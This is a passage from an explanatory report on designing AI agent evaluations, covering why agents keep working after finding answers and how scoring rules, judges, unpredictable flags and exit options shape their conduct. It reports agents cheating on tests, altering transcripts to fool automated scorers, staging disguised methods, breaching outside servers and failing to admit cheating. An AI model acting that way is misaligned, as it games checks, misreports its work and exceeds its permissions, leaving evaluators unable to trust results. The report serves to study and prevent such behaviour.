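Each volunteer received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add up neighbouring numbers, 224 sums to a sheet. The experimenter took away the volunteer's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up waiting for the volunteer to stop after five and a half hours. Orne then made the task more obviously pointless. After each sheet, volunteers picked up a card with their next instruction, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still carried on for several hours. When Orne asked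 them why afterwards, they described the work as meaningful, for example as a test of endurance.

The July agents also could not see what the evaluator was measuring, assumed it included more than the visible task, and worked for a long time on that assumption. In both cases, the assumption made otherwise useless work seem sensible.

The parallel with Orne's volunteers fails in several places. The July agents had an answer they could hand in for full marks, and they broke their instructions to make it look acceptable. The volunteers had no such answer and did exactly what the experimenter told them. They also had to make up a purpose for themselves, while the agents had documents to support their belief.

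The experiment also mixes two causes an investigator would want to separate. Every card told the volunteer to continue, much as test software does, so obedience may explain some of the persistence. The volunteers' explanations came afterwards and could have been rationalisations. Another demonstration in the same article isolates the effect of the setting better. Acquaintances whom Orne asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically asked why, while others he asked to do them as part of an experiment typically asked where.

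### Finding the pattern in transcripts

An investigator can begin with a count. If the correct answer first appears at action $k$ and the agent submits at action $n$, the agent took

$$n - k - 1$$

actions in between. An agent that sees its flag at action 40 and submits it at action 41 scores zero. If the run is cut off before the agent submits, the count is $n - k$, where $n$ is the last action, and it is only a minimum, because the agent might have continued for much longer. Time and tokens are useful alongside the count, since a single action can be a one-line command or a program that runs for an hour.

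A flag is easy to find with a text search. For a coding task, the investigator can run the hidden tests on the program as it stood after each change and mark the first version that passes. It also helps to mark the first action at which the agent acknowledges that it has the answer, since a long gap between the answer's appearance and this acknowledgement suggests that the agent failed to notice it. The investigator can also mark the first action at which the agent could have worked out the answer, which is the only usable mark for July agents that avoided looking at their flags.

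It is not always clear when a task starts or ends. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control simulated robots, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 requested 15 steps of gripper opening to put down a mug. The task counted as complete after the first step, and the episode closed. If the other 14 steps had run, they would have looked like over-acting, but the agent had requested them before it succeeded. In another run, Kimi K3 declared its task complete at step 861 and kept issuing commands, but the task was unfinished. The investigator therefore has to judge completion by the state of the task, not by what the agent declares.

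The count shows which runs continued for a long time, but not why. To find the cause, someone has to read what the agent did and wrote after the mark. The table lists the signs that would point to each cause.

| Cause | What the transcript shows after the answer |
|---|---|
| Expected method check | Work on how the answer was obtained or how the record looks; mentions of a judge or scorer |
| Reasoning that runs on | Long reasoning with few or no actions |
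| Failure to notice | Routine steps towards a goal already reached; no mention of having finished |
| Re-checking | Tests whose result could change the answer |
| Prompting by software | New work directly after an automatic message |
| Unrequested extra work | Changes to other things, often after the agent has acknowledged that the task is done |

A run can show several of these signs. An agent may re-check its flag for good reasons and later carry on because it expects a judge to check its method, so it is better to label the cause of each stretch than to give the whole run one cause.

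A language model can do most of the reading, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for METR, but people need to check its labels. Gloaguen and colleagues compared a model's labels with their own on 50 transcripts. About 80% of the model's labels were right, and it found 75% of the labels that people had given. If a model with this accuracy labels the agent as worried about a judge in 100 runs, it is right about roughly 80 of them and has missed about 27 others. Its total of 100 is close to the true total of about 107, even though a fifth of its labels are wrong, so the labels are better for estimating how common a cause is than for judging a particular run.

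Gloaguen and colleagues gave their model only the agents' actions and tool outputs, because they found that the agents' written reasoning misled it. An investigator looking for a belief about scoring also needs the reasoning, but can have the actions labelled first and the reasoning read separately. A person should then review the cases where the two results differ.

If the behaviour is rare, the sample that people check should include some runs that the model flagged, some with a high count that it did not flag, and some ordinary ones. A purely random sample may miss it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report a search of past transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At least 0.3% of the center's Cybench runs had succeeded by cheating, usually by looking up flags or worked solutions online. At that rate, a random sample of 100 transcripts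 has a 74% chance of containing no such run.

### Assigning the scoring rule at random

Labels cannot show whether an agent would have stopped if it had not expected a method check. The most direct way to find out is a randomised test, in which the experimenter gives every agent the same task and budget but randomly assigns what each is told in its instructions about scoring.

In one group, the statement requires the intended method but leaves open whether anyone will check. In the other, it has the same requirement but adds that the scorer compares only the submitted flag with the stored one. The other five causes should affect both groups about equally, so a difference in how many runs carry on points to the belief about scoring.

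Here is an invented example with 80 runs in each group. The experimenter decides in advance that a run carries on "at length" if the agent takes more than 50 actions after it has the flag. Under the ambiguous statement 12 runs do so, or 15%, and under the clear statement four do, or 5%. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the usual approximation for its 95% interval is

$$0.15 - 0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{80} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{80}}$$

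which gives about 1 to 19 points. If the estimate of 10 points is right, about eight of the 12 long runs happened because the scoring rule was unclear, and the other four would have happened anyway. But the data are also compatible with almost no effect. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a 6% chance of a difference at least this large in either direction if the statement had no effect at all. With 200 runs in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 16 points.

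These calculations treat the runs as independent. If the 80 runs come from only eight tasks, one unusual task can shift the result, and the true interval is wider. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) accounts for this in a similar experiment by resampling whole projects instead of single choices. It tested the effect of adding one sentence for agents whose instruction file contradicted the existing code. With the sentence, 91.4% of the agents' choices followed the code, an increase of 87.2 points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9).

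The two statements should differ only in what they tell the agent about scoring. If the clear statement also told the agent that it may stop once it has the flag, the result would be hard to interpret, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that permission to do nothing has a large effect of its own. To test both effects, an experimenter can use four groups, one for each combination of scoring statement (clear or unclear) and permission to stop (given or not). Another group, told plainly that a judge will check the method, would come closer to the July conditions.

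Analysing only the runs that reached the answer can bias the comparison between the two groups, because the statement may affect which agents get that far. The experimenter can avoid this by starting every run from the same saved point, with the flag already in the agent's memory.

### Rerunning an agent from a fixed point

Saved points also make a second method possible, which works on a single transcript. The investigator restarts the agent many times from just before a particular action and many times from just after it, then compares what happens. If $x$ is the prompt, $A_0, \dots, A_i$ are the actions so far and $m$ is the outcome of interest, the effect of action $A_i$ is

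$$E[m \mid x, A_0, \dots, A_i] - E[m \mid x, A_0, \dots, A_{i-1}]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over reruns. For over-acting, $m$ could be the number of actions after the answer.

Gerson and Aditya used this method in a short research project on why models cheat at games. OpenAI's o3 had to beat a strong opponent at a large version of tic-tac-toe, and could either give up points for a hint or cheat. They took four of its runs and restarted each one 20 times from before and after each action. An early attempt to read the opponent's code made o3 more likely to cheat later, even though the attempt failed and gave it no information. In one run that ended with a hint, the share of reruns that chose the hint over cheating rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 after o3 moved on to a practice game. Gerson and Aditya consider this moderate evidence. With 20 reruns, a share of 0.5 has a 95% interval of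 roughly 0.28 to 0.72, so only large effects can be distinguished from noise.

For over-acting, the natural place to cut the run is where the agent reads the scoring rule. Comparing reruns from before and after that point may understate the rule's effect, because many agents restarted before it will read the rule anyway. The investigator can instead keep the action and change what it returns, so that some reruns see a document with a method check and others see the same document without one.

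The method requires the investigator to restore both the agent's memory and its surroundings, including files, servers and running programs. This is manageable for one agent in a sealed test environment, but it would be very hard for the July runs, where an agent's next step could depend on messages from hundreds of others.

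## Choosing what to check and what to tell the agent

When agents keep working because of what they believe about the scorer, the evaluator can change the scoring, the instructions or both. Honest instructions alone do not solve the problem. An agent with an improperly obtained answer submits it at once if the evaluator says that only the result counts, but has a reason to keep working on how the answer looks if the evaluator announces a method check.

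Suppose 100 agents have unsolvable tasks but can calculate their flags. If only the result is checked, all 100 pass within hours without showing any skill at exploitation. If the method is checked and the check never errs, none of them passes and the score is accurate, but all 100 have a reason to use their budgets looking for a way around the check. In July, agents looking for a way around a check they expected ended up in another company's servers.

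The evaluator could also require the intended method and tell the agent that nobody will check whether it was used. This relies on agents to obey, and many do not. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined the institute's own security tests, where each task has a defined scope and rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

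An unenforced rule also makes comparisons between models unfair. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published guidance on cheating in evaluations in late 2025. On the guidance's opening page, *Background*, CAISI warns that loopholes in effect penalise the models that keep more closely to the intent of their instructions.

The dilemma arises because an agent can have the right answer without having the skill. An evaluator can try to detect such cases or redesign the task to make them rare. The table compares the main designs.

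| Design | Work after the agent has an answer | Cheating | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result counts | Little reason for it | Easy if agents can get the answer improperly | The agent had the right answer |
| Method check announced but not run | Can last for days and gain nothing | Succeeds if the agent simply submits | The agent had the right answer |
| Method check announced and run | Pays if it can satisfy the judge | Has to fool the judge | The agent used the intended method, unless the judge erred |
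| Only the skill can produce the answer | Little reason for it | Has to get round the test environment | The agent has the skill |
| Evaluator reruns the agent's product | Pays if it improves the product | A copied product can pass | The product works |
| Rule left vague | Depends on the agent's guess | Depends on the agent's guess | A mixture of skill and guesswork |

### Running the announced check

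If OpenAI had run the check that its instructions implied, it would have removed the July mismatch between its instructions and its checks, but agents would still have had a reason to make their work look good. The main benefit would have been a more meaningful score, and how much more meaningful depends on how often the judge is right.

The best evidence of how accurate ExploitGym's two judging agents are comes from 58 runs that Wang and colleagues also labelled by hand. The agent used the intended flaw in 30 of these runs and did not in the other 28. The judge based on GPT-5.5 matched every label. The judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56 and wrongly passed two runs that had not used the intended flaw.

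The full procedure would have caught both errors, because people settle every disagreement between the judges. The judges agreed on 93.9% of 313 tasks, which left 19 for people to decide. Anthropic's experiments lacked this safeguard because they used the Claude judge alone.

These results are good, but the sample is small. Even a judge that caught all 28 improper runs could, at 95% confidence, still pass up to 10% of such runs. The Claude judge made two errors in 28 runs, a rate of 7%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%.

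A wrong pass inflates the score. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, and the Claude judge accepted 157 of them. Suppose that this judge passes one improper flag in 14, as it did in the sample, and never rejects a proper one. The number of proper exploits, $H$, then satisfies

$$157 = H + \frac{226 - H}{14}$$

which gives about 152. At the top of the interval, the number would be about 136.

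The same error rate does much more damage when most flags are improper. If agents earn 100 flags and calculate another 1,000, this judge passes the 100 honest runs and about 71 of the others, so about four in ten passes are false. If the scorer's verdicts are also used in training, each false pass makes agents more likely to repeat the disguise that worked.

Wrongly failing an honest agent denies it credit for its work and gives honest agents a reason to spend time making a sound method look convincing. Neither judge failed any of the 30 proper exploits, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

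The sample also provides little evidence about deliberate deception. In most of the runs that ExploitGym rejected, the agent had switched to a different flaw, which is probably easier to spot than a staged break-in. To predict how much effort agents will put into appearances, an evaluator needs to know how much a disguise improves their chances of passing. A disguise is useless if the judge passes 7% of improper runs either way, but well worth the effort if the judge passes 1% of openly calculated flags and 20% of disguised ones. The evaluator can measure this difference by mixing prepared fakes with real runs.

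The judge also needs a record that the agent cannot change, because some of the July agents altered small parts of their transcripts. Whenever METR saw an agent explain why it wanted to do this, the reason was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

Asking the agent how it got its answer does not work well, though it would be easier. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and that they described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

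More information about the task can make a judge more accurate. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript alongside the intended solution. Each model rates, from 1 to 10, its confidence that the agent cheated, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI adds that supplying the intended solution greatly reduced false alarms, particularly on capture-the-flag tasks. Many ExploitGym tasks have no reference exploit, so its judges often have to work without one.

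### Making the answer depend on the skill

If agents can get the right answer only by using the skill being tested, a right answer shows they used it, and the evaluator doesn't need to check their method. The evaluator can then truthfully tell agents that only the answer counts, without inviting them to cheat.

ExploitGym's flags should have worked this way. Wang and colleagues describe them as dynamically generated and inaccessible without a break-in. But a flag that differs from task to task can still be predictable. If a program calculates it from public information with a public formula, an agent can do the same calculation, and a matching flag no longer proves a break-in. A safer flag is a new random string that the test software generates for each run and stores out of the agent's reach.

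Checking for a random string doesn't show that an agent solved the task if the agent can find the string somewhere. CAISI identified three Cybench runs in which GPT-5 succeeded by finding a flag or a worked solution online, and one in which o3 did. It also found that agents had got a flag from a configuration file left in the test environment. Agents also often tried to guess Cybench flags, but never succeeded.

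With unpredictable flags, the July agents would have had no answer to hold back. But the flags would also have needed good protection, because agents with unsolvable tasks would still have been stuck and might have looked for another way to read them. Something similar happened when UK AISI misconfigured a security test and made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but UK AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

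Even a well-protected flag proves only that the agent got in somehow. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests the steps of a break-in separately. Agents work on 41 known flaws in V8 and receive a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it. The 16 tests are grouped into five levels. The lowest checks whether the agent's program runs the faulty code. The next three cover triggering the flaw and gaining increasing control over memory, and the highest checks whether the agent can take control and run code of its choice.

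No model judges the results. In one test, the scorer puts a random number at a location in memory, and the agent's program has to read it back. The scorer runs three rounds with a new number each time and gives credit only if the program succeeds in all of them, so the agent can't pass by reusing a number it saw earlier.

An agent can ask for a grade any number of times. It learns which tests it has passed, but not why it failed the others, and it keeps the credit for every test passed so far. Unlike the July agents, it therefore does not have to guess whether an exploit will count.

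The separate tests also measure how far each model gets. In the main experiments, Claude Mythos Preview ran code of its own choice for 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the other eight models managed this. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws, gained limited control of V8's memory with 13 and reached broader control with two. A pass-or-fail test for running chosen code would have given GPT-5.5 a zero, the same score as a model that could barely trigger a flaw.

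Lee and Brumley's final test relies on particular features of V8, so other programs would need their own tests. The test also rejects some genuine exploits that run code by a different route. They recommend ExploitGym's flag for measuring how many flaws lead to any code execution. Their three-round rule undercounts unreliable exploits. An exploit that works 80% of the time passes all three rounds only about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.512$), although the agent can submit it again.

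Fixed tests can have loopholes too. Lee and Brumley found and closed two in early versions, one that exposed the scorer's secrets and one that let a program fake a crash.

### Rerunning the product on a clean copy

The evaluator can also ask the agent for something runnable, such as the exploit itself. After the agent finishes, the evaluator starts a clean copy of the target with a new flag and runs the exploit against it. The old flag doesn't help, whether the agent captured, calculated or copied it.

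ExploitBench uses clean copies in this way. Its agents may freely change and rebuild their own version of V8, because the scorer runs their programs on versions the agents cannot alter.

This design would have made the July agents' fear of being "poisoned" irrelevant. An agent could calculate its flag first, develop a working exploit later and still pass, because the scorer would check only the exploit. For the same reason, an agent would gain nothing by altering the transcript. It might still spend a long time making its exploit more reliable, but the evaluator would probably welcome that work.

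The evaluator can also run the exploit on a version of the program in which the intended flaw has been fixed. If the exploit still works, it cannot depend on that flaw. Failure is weaker evidence that it does, because the newer version may differ in other ways. In CyberBinGym, the benchmark by Wijayadi and colleagues that supplies programs from before and after a security fix, the two versions differ by a median of about 1,000 lines of source code, so an exploit of another flaw could easily stop working too.

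A rerun also does not show who devised the exploit. An agent that copied a published one would pass the rerun but fail ExploitGym's judge. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can develop an exploit itself still has to restrict access to outside material or read the transcript. Some tasks, such as answering a question about a document, produce nothing that can be run.

### Leaving the rule vague

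Leaving an agent unsure whether anyone will check its method may discourage cheating, because the agent risks being caught and gets no help with fooling the check. But it can also give the agent a reason to keep working after it has the answer. When extra work carries no penalty, even a modest suspicion of a check can make continuing worthwhile.

Vague rules also affect models differently. A model that suspects it will be checked may keep working for hours, while another submits an improper answer and passes. CAISI warns that if some models are more likely to ignore or exploit ambiguous rules, an evaluation may end up measuring that tendency as well as ability.

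The evaluator can tell the agent the rule but keep the details of the test secret, so that the agent cannot prepare for particular tests. CAISI suggests scoring the work with checks the agent does not know about, such as extra tests that run a program on different values from those in the visible tests. These can catch a program that has the expected answers written into it. The instructions can still state that the program must work for every valid input and that the scorer will try inputs the agent has not seen.

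An evaluator can also honestly leave the agent uncertain by checking a random share of runs and announcing the share. If it checks one run in five, an agent that submits a calculated flag still has at least an 80% chance of passing, so the deterrent is weak. But the sample helps the evaluator estimate how many correct flags were obtained properly. Suppose agents submit 200 correct flags and the evaluator checks 40 at random. If 10 of the 40 are improper, about 150 of the 200 are likely to be proper, with a rough 95% range from 125 to 175.

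Announcing a check without running it deters agents only while they believe the announcement. OpenAI has disclosed that its July scorer had no method check, and later models may learn this from their training data. Højmark and colleagues showed that training a model on documents about its grader can change the model's behavior. If agents come to expect empty warnings, true announcements will also have less effect.

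### How CyberBinGym combines isolation with an audit

CyberBinGym combines several of these measures. Wijayadi and colleagues cite the OpenAI incident as a reason for doing so.

Each copy of the target receives a fresh secret flag and runs separately from the agent's tools. The agent can connect only to the services that run the models and to official package repositories, and web search is off. Even when a flag matches, people read the transcript before accepting the exploit. The researchers keep the agent's commands, the replies and the submitted files so they can re-examine runs later.

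CyberBinGym scores one earlier step separately. The agent submits an input that should make the old version of the program fail but not the repaired one, and the scorer tests it on hidden copies of both. Each agent attempted the same 100 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks with a valid triggering input | Tasks with an accepted exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
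| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

Only 26 of the 300 runs ended in an accepted exploit, so it was practical to read the successful transcripts by hand. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, so models would have had to do most of the reading.

The audit accepts an exploit of a different flaw, so these results are not comparable with ExploitGym's. This choice makes sense because Wijayadi and colleagues want to know whether a security update helps an attacker break into systems that have not installed it. An update can help without revealing the exact flaw the attacker uses. In 17 of the 26 successful runs, differences between the two versions pointed the agent directly to the flaw it exploited, and in another seven they affected where it searched.

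This kind of audit makes the score more meaningful, but an agent with the right flag can still be unsure which methods the reviewers will accept, depending on its instructions.

### Stating all the rules and only those

CAISI advises evaluators to state in the instructions "all and only the rules" they intend to enforce. It revised its own instructions after searching its transcripts for cheating.

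CVE-Bench tests whether agents can use a known flaw to cause a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Hamin and Edelman report that in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version, agents succeeded by cheating, for example by overwhelming the server with data. The instructions did not include the rule that agents had to use the given flaw.

Another rule was too broad. The old CVE-Bench instructions limited agents to the information they were given and warned that looking up more details about the flaw would make them fail. But CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. An agent that followed the instructions would have avoided this legitimate method, so its score would have understated its ability.

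The new instructions allow agents to download the source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw or published exploits. Agents must use the described flaw. They are told that causing the effect in some other way will end the task but count as a failure, so they know that the end of the task does not prove they have passed. The clearer rules also led to fewer false alarms from CAISI's transcript reviewers.

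CAISI expects evaluators to enforce the rules as well as state them. If violations are rare, evaluators can find the affected runs afterwards and discard them. If violations are common, they can add a judge to the scoring that automatically fails those runs.

By this standard, OpenAI's July instructions should have included the warning only if OpenAI ran the check. They may also have lacked a rule for agents that saw the flag before breaking in, which would have left the agents to guess. An evaluator could prevent this by writing: "We judge the final exploit. If you see the flag early, report it and carry on. A working exploit of the given flaw will still count."

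A rule can be this specific without explaining how the judge detects violations. An honest agent needs to know what counts as a violation. Explaining the detection method would mainly help an agent trying to fool the judge.

Clear rules also do not guarantee that a pass shows the intended skill, because an agent may find a shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. CAISI counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the agent broke no stated rule, because the measurement depends on what the evaluator meant to test.

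### Comparing the paper, the instructions and the scorer

CAISI also recommends that benchmark developers publish their rules and permissions with the benchmark. CAISI had been running one coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learnt of the difference only by reading their transcripts.

A checklist can reveal such differences before any agent runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, offer one with 30 yes-or-no questions about a benchmark's security. They also built an automatic auditor that achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. The recurring weaknesses they describe include answers the agent can access and judges it can influence through what it writes.

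A comparison of scoring rules can be shorter. The evaluator marks each statement below true or false for the paper, for the instructions and for the running scorer. Any disagreement needs an explanation or a correction before the test begins. For the July runs, the second statement would have been true of the paper and the instructions but false of the scorer.

1. The agent must submit the right answer.
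2. A right answer fails if the agent used a method other than the intended one.
3. A person or a model checks the method in every run that has the right answer.
4. An agent that sees the answer early can still pass.
5. The agent may look up outside material.
6. The agent may work with other agents.
7. Nobody can find or calculate the answer without using the skill.
8. The agent learns during the run whether it has passed.
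9. The agent can earn credit by showing that the task is impossible.

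## Ending the run and accepting that a task cannot be done

Some measures work even if the agent is still mistaken about the scorer. The evaluator can end the run for the agent, or give the agent a good reason to end it honestly.

### Stopping on success

The simplest way to keep an agent from continuing after it has the answer is to end the run as soon as it succeeds. Inspect can do this when a tool's output matches the stored flag. For a coding task, the software can run the hidden tests after each change and stop when they pass.

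If a run ends as soon as the agent prints the correct answer, the agent can tell from a run that continues that it has not yet succeeded. It could print thousands of guesses and wait for one of them to end the run. This could work if the answer is a short number, but it is hopeless if the answer is a long random flag.

The larger problem is that an agent may match its flag without completing the task. In July, this rule would have ended a run when the agent calculated its flag, and the run would have counted as a pass even though the agent had not broken in. Agents that avoided their flags would have kept going, and they might have avoided them even more because other agents would have disappeared from the channel right after looking.

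When a judge has to assess the method, the software can pause the run when the flag matches and call the judge. If a rejection ends the run, an agent that sees its flag too early really is "poisoned". If the agent resumes work instead, it learns that a judge exists and has rejected its method. This helps an honest agent correct its approach, but it also helps a dishonest agent hide its method better. Limiting the number of reviews reduces both effects.

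### Credit for reporting that a task is impossible

Ending the run on success does not help an agent whose task is unsolvable. Suppose the evaluator also lets the agent end its run by reporting that the permitted means cannot work, and gives it credit $e$, between 0 and 1, for doing so. For the agent in the earlier calculation, which was 90% sure of a method check, submitting its improper flag was worth 0.10 and continuing to work was worth 0.144. If $e$ is 0.2, reporting is worth more than either, and the agent stops.

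The same credit also rewards the agent for giving up on solvable tasks. If it has a 15% chance of solving one, it scores higher on average by declaring the task impossible and taking the 0.2 credit. Any credit $e$ large enough to stop the first agent has this effect on tasks where the chance of success is below $e$, and those hard tasks matter most in a test of maximum ability.

The temptation is weaker if the evaluator pays only for reports that prove true. An agent that thinks its task is unsolvable with probability $u$ then expects $ue$ from a report. With $e = 0.2$, the first agent stops only if

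$$u > \frac{0.144}{0.2} = 0.72$$

Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of success and believes there is a 30% chance that its task is unsolvable. The expected value of reporting that the task can't be done is only 0.06, so the agent keeps working.

Even a well-checked credit may not end the run early, because the agent can use its whole budget first and report at the end. Suppose an agent is sure that its task is unsolvable, and more work has a 5% chance of producing a record that fools the judge. If it can tell whether the work succeeded, working first and reporting after a failure is worth

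$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.24$$

This is more than the 0.2 for reporting now. The agent would spend days on a deception and then, most of the time, file an honest report. It would stop sooner only if the penalty for the extra work were more than 0.04, or if the credit shrank as it used its budget. A shrinking credit also pressures honest agents to give up early.

The evaluator can count correct reports of impossible tasks separately from solved tasks, so that the reports do not affect the measure of ability. But the separate count will influence the agent only if the agent values it.

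An evaluator can easily check a report that a task is impossible if they have a working solution, which shows that the report is false, or if they created the obstacle on purpose. Otherwise, someone has to examine the agent's reason. PHASEONE10841, for instance, concluded that its target discards the output of the faulty code. A specialist could confirm this from the source code, though the flaw might still be exploitable in a way the agent had missed. Rewarding agents for naming a specific obstacle that someone can check is therefore safer than rewarding them for just answering "impossible". The evaluator can also mix in tasks with known solutions to measure how often agents give up wrongly.

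Agents currently seem more likely to miss that a task is impossible than to call a solvable task impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable planning tasks, and wrongly declared a task unsolvable in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. Not every model errs in this direction, since Claude Opus 4.7 tended to stop early on ExploitGym. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible could also make false reports more common.

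### What happens when agents have a way out

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the best-known test of whether agents use an option to stop when a task cannot be done. It takes coding tasks from two established benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. Some tasks have one expected value changed, for example requiring a function to return 5 where the instructions imply 4. Others have a second test added that contradicts an existing one. The agents were told to follow the written description and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. No honest solution can pass these tests, so every pass is cheating.

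On the harder set, based on repairs to real software, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests and o3 on 49%. The agents could say that the tests were wrong, but they could not end the run early. The software running the agents gave them feedback on failed submissions and made them complete a fixed number of turns.

Zhong and colleagues then told the agents that if they found an error in the task, they should submit a particular phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

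The exit lowered GPT-5's cheating rate more than the instruction to stop did. A looser prompt without that instruction had produced a rate of 66% on the same tasks, so the instruction alone had lowered it by only 12 percentage points. On simpler programming problems, where agents worked without tools, the prompt's wording had a much larger effect. The strictest of four prompts lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the problems.

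The experiment gave no credit for using the exit. It therefore supports offering an exit, but doesn't show how much credit agents should get for using it or whether giving credit would lead them to abandon solvable tasks.

Newer models still cheat on these tasks when they have a reason to keep trying. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reran the software-repair set and found cheating in 60% of finished runs by Claude Opus 4.8, 30% by Claude Sonnet 5 and 22% by Claude Fable 5. The experiment varied what the agents remembered from earlier work, so it was not a replication of the exit result.

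Gomez (2026) ran the closest later test, in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Eight models worked on nine programming problems that were solvable but had faulty tests. Some agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

| What the agents had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
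| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault. Agents could have mentioned the fault in their submitted answers without any tool, but they rarely did, even when their reasoning showed that they had noticed it.

The agents did not use the tool as an excuse to give up. They solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed the most reports, and its runs with a report were longer than those without. Unlike the exit in ImpossibleBench, this tool did not end the run, so it made agents more honest without making them stop sooner.

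The study's results all come from nine problems, a small sample for a claim about agents in general. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the benefit of the tool cannot be separated from the benefit of that advice. Gomez also warns that where many agents interact, some may file false or forged reports.

### Screening out unsolvable tasks

An evaluator can try to remove unsolvable tasks before the test begins. If a task has a reference solution, the evaluator can run it in the test environment and see whether it passes. Many ExploitGym tasks have none. A successful attempt would prove that such a task is solvable, but the evaluator can't rule out a solution however many attempts fail. After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

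Dropping every task that no model has solved would have removed most of the tasks discussed on the July channel. It would also remove tasks that only a better model can solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test that used some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, captured the intended flag legitimately in 1.3% of runs. At that rate, 100 attempts at a task would all fail about 27% of the time.

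Reference solutions can also give false confidence that a task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues wanted their software-repair tasks to be impossible, so they kept an altered task only if the original fix and an empty change both failed its tests. This check removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. But a test file that does not run fails every solution, so tasks with broken test files pass the check. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used the benchmark and excluded 54 of 348 tasks with one changed value and 66 of 348 with contradictory tests because their altered test files were broken. Zhong and colleagues had no reference solutions for the simpler programming problems, so they skipped the check there.

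Removing something essential is not a completely reliable way to make a task impossible either. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed the tools that each task seemed to require. Human reviewers confirmed that more than 94% of a sample of 283 tasks were impossible, but an agent might still have been able to complete the rest.

Thorough screening is even harder in training because there are so many tasks. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but reports that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A task that worked when someone checked it may be impossible a week later because a server is down.

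Even screening that removed every impossible task would leave very hard ones, which an agent may not be able to tell from impossible ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played puzzles such as Wordle at five levels of difficulty, with opportunities to cheat built in. Most cheated more as the puzzles got harder. ImpossibleBench, however, found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. It is unclear, then, how much cheating would remain after screening.

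### Budgets and a price on actions

A budget limits futile work directly. With a two-hour limit, no July agent could have spent days on the channel. But OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and some agents solve hard tasks only after many hours.

ImpossibleBench measured a small trade-off in giving agents more attempts. When agents could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure, their average pass rate on the original software-repair tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

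Repeated failure may make cheating more likely. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern in three models' internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before an agent cheated. Weakening it moderately made the model Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but weakening it too much made the model interpret failing tests as passing.

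An evaluator with access to a model's internals might use such a signal to decide when to end a run, but this would sometimes stop honest agents. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished runs that cheated from runs that succeeded honestly, but not from runs that failed honestly.

A more flexible measure is to penalize each action. Some benchmarks already score efficiency, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. None of the results described here test whether a penalty stops agents from taking unnecessary actions.

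A penalty can influence an agent's decision only if the agent expects it. OpenAI deducts points for long answers on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. Astra loses about 3.5 points out of 100 because its answers average 3,185 characters. But OpenAI does not describe the deduction in the models' prompts, so a model that has not learned of it elsewhere has no reason to write less.

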